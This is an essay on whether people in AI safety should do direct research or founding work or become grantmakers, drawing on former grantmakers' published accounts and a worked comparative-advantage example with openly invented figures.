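Holden Karnofsky was co-CEO of Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, when he announced a leave of at least three months to try direct work on AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, gave two reasons. He thought that AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within the decade (though he didn't consider this more likely than not) and that he might help more through direct work than through grantmaking. He also thought he was better suited to building several organisations than to running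 one indefinitely. He planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that systematic tests show to be too risky.

A reader who posts as Cinera was surprised, because they had expected Karnofsky to do much more for AI safety as head of a large funder. Another commenter, catherio, replied that his new work was still a form of leadership, because he would be coordinating other people, not writing code or research papers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the funder's main donors, agreed with Cinera that the old job had a lot of leverage. But he was "somewhat relieved" by the move, because he thought very few people knew enough to work on the problem directly. Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky, thought it could even make sense for him to learn machine learning and complete some research projects before building a team.

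Karnofsky also had a successor ready. He and the donors had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation could run without him, and Berger already managed more than half of its staff and giving. Karnofsky's choice is therefore a poor guide for someone whose post would stay empty.

Karnofsky left for good in April 2024, when Berger announced in Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky would continue his work on AI risk at Carnegie. By then he was no longer much involved in grants, but people were unsure how much he still influenced them. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he wanted to end this confusion, especially as his wife was president of Anthropic, and to get away from the power that comes with directing money. He would miss his colleagues but hoped to meet people outside his usual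 network. He still had a financial interest in AI after leaving, and a reader, Adam Scholl, thought this conflict of interest was more alarming in someone influencing national policy, since a pause in AI development could cost Karnofsky a fortune. Karnofsky replied that his wife wasn't planning to sell all her shares.

According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that safety work used to be frustrating and provide little feedback but now offers many concrete projects with clear goals, and he lists 39 of them. If he is right, direct work has become more attractive since he worked on grants, though grantmaking may have changed too. He was already doing direct work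 when he argued this, so he may see it more favourably than someone still at a funder would.

Ajeya Cotra spent about six years at Coefficient before she made a grant, mostly writing long research reports. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, hundreds of people lost grants its foundation had promised them, or feared they would. Cotra helped with the emergency applications and made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She told 80,000 Hours that she liked parts of the work but couldn't dig into any project properly. A year later she took over the technical safety portfolio, whose previous staff had all left. She wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and to answer the best objections. Until then, most decisions had depended on whether the applicant seemed to be a good researcher who cared about safety.

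Her main attempt was a detailed call for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She is fairly happy with it, though she admits a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort. She thinks the preparation helped her work with researchers to improve their ideas. But she had trouble hiring people for a plan she hadn't fully worked out, and suspects she might have got through the applications faster alone.

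Cotra was also lonely. Karnofsky had been her manager and used to argue with her about the substance of her work. After he left, she wrote a long memo about her approach, hoping the remaining leaders would argue with her about it. They had less time and knew less about AI, so they expressed some doubts and let her go ahead. Berger had succeeded Karnofsky, but Cotra still had no one to argue with, so the funder did lose something when Karnofsky left.

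Cotra took a four-month sabbatical in autumn 2024, then returned to advise Emily Oehlsen, the new head of Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks. She found that she was working more and that it felt easier, but she still left. During a trial at METR, she said that a narrower organisation would let her go deeper, which would probably be more satisfying. If she were starting again, she would probably apply to an AI safety group instead of a funder. She was describing what suits her, and she didn't claim that METR would make her more useful.

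Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund mostly made grants alongside other jobs. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Asya Bergal (2023) said that managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. Many, including the researchers Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, had left to concentrate on their main work. The fund had gone from making 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Managers discussed grants less, and Bergal thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". She found it hard to recruit replacements and blamed herself in part, because she wasn't convinced that people doing good direct work should take on grantmaking as well.

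Rebecca Kagan, another former manager, left when her duties on the board of the fund's parent charity took up too much time after the FTX collapse. She didn't come back because she had become sceptical of how the fund worked. She thought busy people with little training or supervision had a fair amount of power. They moved money mainly within their own social circles, and applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get a grant. Kagan wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

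In 2026 the remaining managers decided to close the fund. One of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and took a very different view of full-time staff from Kagan's. This manager thought that people who only make grants spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work to develop deep views of their own, and so find it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook. Legal and reputational risks frustrated the same manager, because the grants that seemed most exciting often created the most trouble for the charity that housed the fund. The managers also had other opportunities that felt more impactful. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together.

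These departures are some evidence against the claim that AI safety urgently needs more grantmakers. The managers knew the job well, and the one who wrote the announcement doubted that a lack of time to evaluate grants was the main obstacle to spending billions effectively. But some of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time, including through Lightcone Commons, so they hadn't lost faith in grantmaking. The fund's grants averaged only about $35,000 in the year to March 2023, so a manager could spend many evenings on them and still direct much less money than someone at Coefficient. The fund's successor will have a full-time team, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

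Kagan and the manager who announced the closure could both be right. A part-time grantmaker with a demanding job may rely on friends' opinions because she has no time to look further, while a full-time grantmaker risks letting her views stagnate, as Brewer described.

### Why others joined or stayed

Hazell left Coefficient in 2026 for another funder, Astralis, and still thinks people who know AI safety well underrate grantmaking. He didn't originally choose it for its impact. When he finished graduate school, it was the only AI safety job open to him, he liked the look of his future colleagues, and he was running out of savings. He changed his mind about its value after seeing what small early grants had led to. But he warns that grantmakers seldom go deep into a question and get little recognition, because their friends may never hear about an excellent grant.

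Although he is writing a recruitment post, he thinks most people in AI safety should do direct work, and that the choice might be close for someone who could either start an ambitious organisation or take a senior grantmaking job. He admits that he can't describe many of the best results he knows about because they are too sensitive. Readers therefore have to take much of his case on trust, although he suggests that serious applicants ask grantmakers for more examples.

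Mendel moved in the opposite direction to Cotra, from research to grantmaking. As a researcher he kept odd hours and worked on whatever interested him, mostly unusual mathematical ideas. As a grantmaker he has a team, a manager and a list of things to get done. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he reports that he enjoys this more than he expected, even though he has given up publishing. Talking to researchers about strategy satisfies much of the same curiosity as doing research. At conferences he sees people giving talks who wouldn't be there without his grants. His manager keeps pushing him to take on bigger projects, and he thinks he has become more ambitious as a result.

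Mendel joined Coefficient's technical team about two months after Cotra began her sabbatical from leading it. Their work was related, but she had been lonely and he was delighted. The difference must be partly temperament, since Cotra wants to get to the bottom of a question and Mendel is content to think about it at a higher level. But he also had an encouraging manager, and generalist colleagues who handled matters such as whether a grantee had a healthy board, while she had been trying to build a programme with little support from above. Cotra concluded that she had paid too little attention to such things, and now thinks that a person's manager and the two or three people they talk to most can completely change how a job feels.

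Mendel's colleague also came to rate grantmaking more highly over the same year. He believes Mendel had far more effect on interpretability and theory as a grantmaker than he would have had through direct work, and concludes that most technical safety researchers don't take grantmaking nearly seriously enough. But a researcher whose expertise the funder already has would make less difference than Mendel did, so even if the colleague is right about Mendel, his judgement doesn't extend to most researchers.

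Bergal's other move was between two kinds of grantmaking. When she joined Coefficient in 2021, she spent half her time on technical safety and half on capacity building, which brings more capable people into the field through training programmes, events and student groups. She switched to capacity building full-time, partly because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She believes the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a lot since then. If her original estimate was roughly right, a researcher deciding whether to become a grantmaker in 2021 needed to know which team she would join, because she might have had only a fraction of the impact on the technical safety team.

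Bergal's estimate is an intuition, but she has some evidence that capacity building changes careers. In 2023 Coefficient surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation her team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. The team funds a large share of such programmes, so this figure would be high even if it chose between them badly. Bergal thinks many new recruits at groups like Redwood and METR would do more good by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation. That is itself direct work, and she doesn't advise them to become grantmakers.

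Joe Carlsmith was mainly a researcher during his nearly seven years at Coefficient, so his happy account of that time shouldn't count in favour of grantmaking. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he is grateful for the time and space to work out what he thought about AI, which Cotra didn't get as a grantmaker. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to see at first hand the developments he had been writing about, though he wasn't sure this was the right decision. He also remembers a dinner where colleagues in global health were discussing a grant, and how heavily it weighed on them that real children would live or die.

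### Refusals, flattery and friendships

People who make grants disagree about how much good the job does, but they describe similar social drawbacks. Linch Zhang, who made grants part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, enjoys giving feedback and had often urged other organisations to give more of it to rejected applicants. As a grantmaker, he decided that detailed feedback was rarely worth the time. Most proposals he seriously considered and then rejected failed because the applicant didn't seem right for the project, which is awkward to tell someone and hard to fix with a few comments. He felt sad that people trying hard to improve the world didn't get the careful attention they deserved.

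Zhang thinks applicants are wrong to feel grateful to him, since the money isn't his and gratitude can turn funding into an exchange of favours. He tried not to become too friendly with grantees. At first he recused himself if he had even a slight connection to the applicant, but he later did so only for closer relationships. In a small field, the grantmaker who knows an applicant personally often knows most about the work, and if she recuses herself, a colleague has to decide with less information. Keeping their distance therefore helps grantmakers stay impartial, but it means they know less about the work they are judging, and they may lose friends.

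Zhang also found that evaluating grants made less difference than he had expected, because another funder would probably have approved the best ones. He thought most of the value came from saving time for other grantmakers and for applicants. He wrote this while FTX's foundation was still making grants, so good applicants had more funders to apply to than they did a year later.

James Özden, who funds animal advocacy and other causes, noticed within a month or two of becoming a grantmaker that people treated him differently. Many now wanted to catch up, or asked for his opinion on subjects he knew little about. They agreed with him more often and laughed at his jokes, which he says aren't good. He worries that this inflates his ego. He has also become more suspicious than he would like, and when people he knew before the job want to meet socially, he sometimes wonders whether they are hoping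 for money.

The other strain is refusing people. Some of those Özden turns down are friends, and some groups have warned him that they would have to lay off staff or even close without his money. When he refused and neither happened, he trusted them less. He usually hears about a group's problems from other people, so he trusts grantees more when they tell him about their failures. Hazell found it especially hard to refuse proposals that might have been good enough because nobody had time to evaluate them. He also had to word his emails carefully, because a clumsy sentence from a funder can worry an applicant much more than the writer intends.

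Özden doesn't work on AI safety, but these problems may well be worse there, since so many grantmakers and grantees are friends or former colleagues. When he ran nonprofits, he sought out funders just as people now seek him out. He is glad he no longer has to raise money for his own salary, which many people doing direct work still worry about.

### How far can anyone rely on these accounts?

Many of these accounts are partly advertisements. Mendel was hiring. Hazell had run hiring rounds, was about to join another funder, and took comments on his draft from Brewer, who still makes grants at Coefficient. Bergal wants people to start the kind of organisation that her team funds. Even Carlsmith, who wasn't recruiting anyone, showed his post to the communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it. The complaints in these accounts are therefore probably more reliable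 than the praise, though none of this makes any of the accounts wrong.

People who regret becoming grantmakers seldom publish anything about it. Someone who hated the job and went back to research may soon need a grant from her former employer. Cotra's account comes closest to regret, and she could be frank without much risk because she was already well known and had other good options. Researchers who turned down a grantmaking job and later wished they had taken it don't usually say so publicly either.

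The writers also tend to rate highly the work they are doing or about to do. Karnofsky found direct work more promising as he moved towards it, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers felt their other projects were more impactful as they closed the fund, and Mendel came to rate grantmaking more highly after a year of it. They may have correctly chosen the better job, or they may have grown attached to their choices, and readers can't tell which from these accounts.

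Even a larger and franker collection of accounts would be incomplete, because nobody observes the career they didn't take. Mendel can list the projects he funded but not the papers he would have written at Apollo. Cotra's comparison is better than most because she has done both research and grantmaking for the same employer. She was happier doing research, but she can't know whether another year of it would have done more good than $25 million in grants for testing AI agents.

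## Who should choose direct work, and who should choose grantmaking?

Someone who would make a good grantmaker is often also good at research or running an organisation, so she can't easily choose between them based on her strengths alone. A more useful question, based on the idea of comparative advantage from trade economics, is how much better she would be in each job than whoever would otherwise do it.

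### Comparative advantage

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains the idea with the example of two people, Carlie and Dave, who could each work in research or outreach. The table shows how much good each would do in either job.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do outreach. If each field has only one vacancy, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, which produces 8 units of good, compared with 6 if they swap. Dave should do research even though he is worse at it than Carlie and better at outreach, because moving him out of outreach loses only 3 units, while moving her would lose 5.

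The same can happen if one of the jobs is grantmaking. A researcher may be a funder's best candidate and still do more good by staying in research, if the funder's second choice is nearly as good and nobody could take over her work.

This reasoning only works if other people respond to what she does. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie should take the research job, because a second outreach worker adds nothing. If a funder would leave its post empty, as Coefficient says it often does, the researcher has nobody to swap with, so she can just compare what she would add in each job. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with that comparison and adjusting it only if she learns something about the other candidates. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

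Comparing strengths works best between people who know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and someone called Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and help fund it. They agreed that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so the choice was fairly clear, even though Todd might have done more good by earning if Matt's choice were left out of the comparison. Two friends who each had offers from the same funder and the same laboratory could make this comparison in an afternoon.

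### Three conditions for direct work

Catherine Brewer wrote in a 2025 recruitment post that a person should probably do direct work if three conditions are all met: they have a very strong view about which single problem matters most, the details matter so much that doing the work themselves is much better than finding someone else to do it, and they have reason to think they would be extremely good at it.

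Brewer says people who don't meet all three conditions should "at least consider" grantmaking, for example if they could probably find others to do the direct work "within an order of magnitude or two as well". This includes people whose substitutes would be only a hundredth as good as they are.

Whether a researcher should leave direct work to fund substitutes depends on what they cost. Suppose her work each year is worth as much as $5 million in grants that just meet the funding bar, and each substitute costs $250,000. A substitute who is a tenth as good produces $500,000 of value, which is $250,000 more than a grant of the same size at the bar. She would have to find and fund 20 of them to match her own work, at a total cost of $5 million, which a $30 million budget would cover.

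A substitute who is a hundredth as good produces only $50,000 of value for $250,000, so funding any number of them does less good than spending the money almost anywhere else. Such a substitute meets the funding bar only if the researcher's own work is worth at least $25 million a year. Brewer's "order of magnitude" is therefore plausible for a very good researcher, but the "or two" applies to hardly anyone.

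The 20 substitutes must also not be leaving other valuable safety work. If each leaves safety work worth $125,000 a year, the gain per person halves and she needs 40. At $250,000, there is no gain, however many she finds. Kim describes how the search can fail when a grantmaker persuades someone to apply, then realises while evaluating the application that they aren't right for the project and has to refuse them.

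People funded to do a project in someone else's place may also drift away from it. One critic of the push to expand AI safety thinks it is very difficult to keep other people working on the right problem, because they slip into an easier one that turns out to be useless. This matters most to a researcher with an unusual agenda, who may find plenty of capable people willing to accept a grant for work that only sounds like her idea.

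Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reviews the evidence on many kinds of work. The top 1% produce about 3–4% of the output in jobs such as cooking or delivering mail, but over 80% in some fields. In science, past citations predict future ones, so the differences aren't all luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) concludes that a researcher who moves from a field where she is at the 80th percentile to one where she is at the 90th or 95th could multiply her expected output several times. By the same logic, a modest advantage over other researchers may be worth a lot, and a researcher who has one should be slow to give it up.

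But citations can exaggerate the differences, since scientists tend to cite whatever everyone else cites. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review suspected that the second-best person's work is usually not much worse than the best person's. If so, good substitutes are more common than citation counts suggest, and Brewer's argument for grantmaking is stronger.

Brewer thinks people often choose direct work for bad reasons. Some have never tried anything like grantmaking and assume they would dislike it, which is easy to check. Others assume the funder could hire someone just as good. Brewer considers this an unhelpful way to think about the choice, but whether the funder could hire someone just as good can change the value of the job by a factor of five, so a candidate should find out.

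Brewer's conditions also leave out whether the person would be good at making grants. Someone can have no favourite problem, be only competent at research, and still do more harm than good when granting $30 million.

### Founding an organisation

A founder can direct more work than a lone researcher and controls the details more closely than a grantmaker. Julian Hazell sees the choice between founding an organisation and taking a senior grantmaking job as a close call, and thinks founding and scaling very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

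Buhl prefers founding one project to persuading others to found a couple, but Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues the opposite. In its simplest form, the argument is that a person can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Bergal and Buhl differ mainly in how easy they assume recruitment is. In the example, Bergal assumes that the equally talented friend wasn't going to do the work anyway, while Buhl expects such people to be busy already.

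*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little. Its author helped build MATS and admits to a conflict of interest. Applications from people who want to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, and applications from would-be fellows even faster, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. He blames a shortage of training programmes and founders. He also thinks the cautious, theoretical people who tend to worry about AI are often not the kind who start organisations, so people who can do both are rare.

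A critic in the comments agreed that more people should found organisations but thought these arguments were weak. In his view, the best safety organisations came from people who had also written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problems. He expected that young people encouraged to start something in "AI Safety" would mostly end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. The author replied that he knew of only two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. That count doesn't measure how much good the 150 do, but it suggests that the outcome the critic expected has been uncommon so far.

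Kim points out that running a project and knowing which projects the field needs are different skills. Someone who has both, and keeps coming back to one gap she wants to fill, should probably start a project. Someone who sees five gaps and would be happy for others to fill them is better suited to grantmaking, especially if she doesn't enjoy managing staff.

A founder can also start small. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organisations and takes about four weeks to decide. If nobody joins in the first six months, she will have lost much less than if she had left research for several years, and she will have learned how hard it is to recruit people to an idea, which is useful for a grantmaker to know.

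### Two candidates

Suppose the same funder offers a job to two people. Ines is a strong researcher with a distinctive agenda that few others understand. Will is a generalist who knows people across the field and would otherwise work at a policy nonprofit. Either would handle $30 million a year. The funder would spend $20 million of that anyway, and the other $10 million would go to grants at the funding bar that would otherwise wait a year and lose 20% of their value. The table applies the earlier formula to invented figures.

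| | Ines | Will |
|---|---|---|
| A year of direct work | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Share of it that nobody else would do | 90% | 50% |
| **Value of staying in direct work** | **$4.5 million** | **$0.5 million** |
| Better choices on $20 million | 15%, or $3.0 million | 25%, or $5.0 million |
| Paying $10 million a year sooner | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Share that no replacement would achieve | 60% | 40% |
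| **Value of grantmaking** | **$3.0 million** | **$2.8 million** |

Will would improve the grants more than Ines would, because most of them are outside her specialty, but the funder could replace him more easily, so Ines would add slightly more as a grantmaker. She should still stay in research, where she adds $1.5 million more, and he should take the grantmaking job.

Changing one input at a time can reverse either answer.

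| Change | Direct work | Grantmaking |
|---|---|---|
| The funder has nobody else to hire instead of Ines | $4.5 million | $5.0 million |
| A colleague would continue Ines's research 60% as well | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Waiting a year would destroy half the value of the delayed grants Ines would make | $4.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Ines finds a $1 million project worth ten times the bar | $4.5 million | $8.3 million |
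| Will's offer is from a fund a tenth of the size | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Will's choices are 10% worse than the funder's would have been | $0.5 million | $0 |

Ines's decision could easily change. She could reasonably believe that any of the first three changes applies, and each is enough to make grantmaking slightly better. The fourth makes it far better, but she can't be sure she will find such a project, and she should count only the value it adds beyond what its founder would otherwise have done. She should also check her estimate of her own research, because the two careers are about equal if it is worth $3.3 million a year instead of $5 million.

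Will's decision is safer in one respect, because he would still do more good at the funder than at the nonprofit even if the funder could replace 90% of what he would add. But he is relying on the $10 million that is supposedly waiting to be granted. If that money would have gone out on time without him, he has to make the other grants over 6% better to match his current work, and neither he nor the funder could detect an improvement that small. If he could found an organisation that adds $3 million a year, he should probably do that instead.

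The figures cover one year, so they leave out what Ines would lose if she later returned to research out of practice. That potential loss gives her another reason to stay, while Will has less to lose.

### Testing the choice before committing

Both candidates could replace some of these guesses with evidence. 80,000 Hours suggests reading the payout reports that Effective Altruism Funds publishes on its grants and working out how to evaluate some of them, including what to ask before renewing. A candidate could make this a forecasting exercise by picking 20 grants from several years ago, writing down how likely each was to achieve its stated goals, and then looking up what happened.

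She will find no clear outcome for some of the grants, as Sempere did, and 20 grants are far too few to show whether she can spot rare successes. But she will learn whether she is badly overconfident about people's plans, and whether she still enjoys the work by the fifteenth proposal. Peter Slattery, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suggested that funders recruit people with strong forecasting records, though he offered this only as an intuition.

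Written evaluations test her reasoning more directly, because other people can disagree with them. 80,000 Hours thinks such side projects can attract a hiring manager's attention, and gives the example of Michael Dickens, who explains his donations in great detail. She could write about three organisations she knows and ask someone who works at each what she got wrong.

For active grantmaking, she should design a project instead. According to a rejection email from Coefficient's 2026 hiring round, posted by an applicant, the best candidates had proposed projects that were plausibly important, neglected and tractable. The Institute for Progress pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal, so she can have strangers judge her idea without applying for a job. A harder test is to ask three suitable people whether they would leave their jobs to run the project. If all three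 refuse, she probably overestimated how many substitutes she could find.

A short stint gives her much better information about the daily work. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows can work as junior grantmakers with Jake Mendel and his colleagues, helping to lead investigations, pitching neglected work to potential grantees and drafting parts of calls for proposals. They get about as much freedom as a new team member. Few people will get a place, but a researcher could ask a funder for a few weeks of paid reviewing, or recommend grants part-time while keeping her job. For someone like Ines, a part-time role may be better than either full-time job.

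She won't learn from a stint who else the funder could hire, so she should ask. 80,000 Hours recommends asking a hiring manager how much the other candidates would achieve in the role and what they would do if they didn't get it. A funder trying to recruit her has a reason to call her irreplaceable, so she should also ask what happened the last few times someone turned down an offer. If those posts stayed empty for a year, the funder is probably right that she would be hard to replace, but if it filled them within a month, she can assume it would fill hers too.

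She should put the same questions to the head of her laboratory, who has just as much reason to flatter her.
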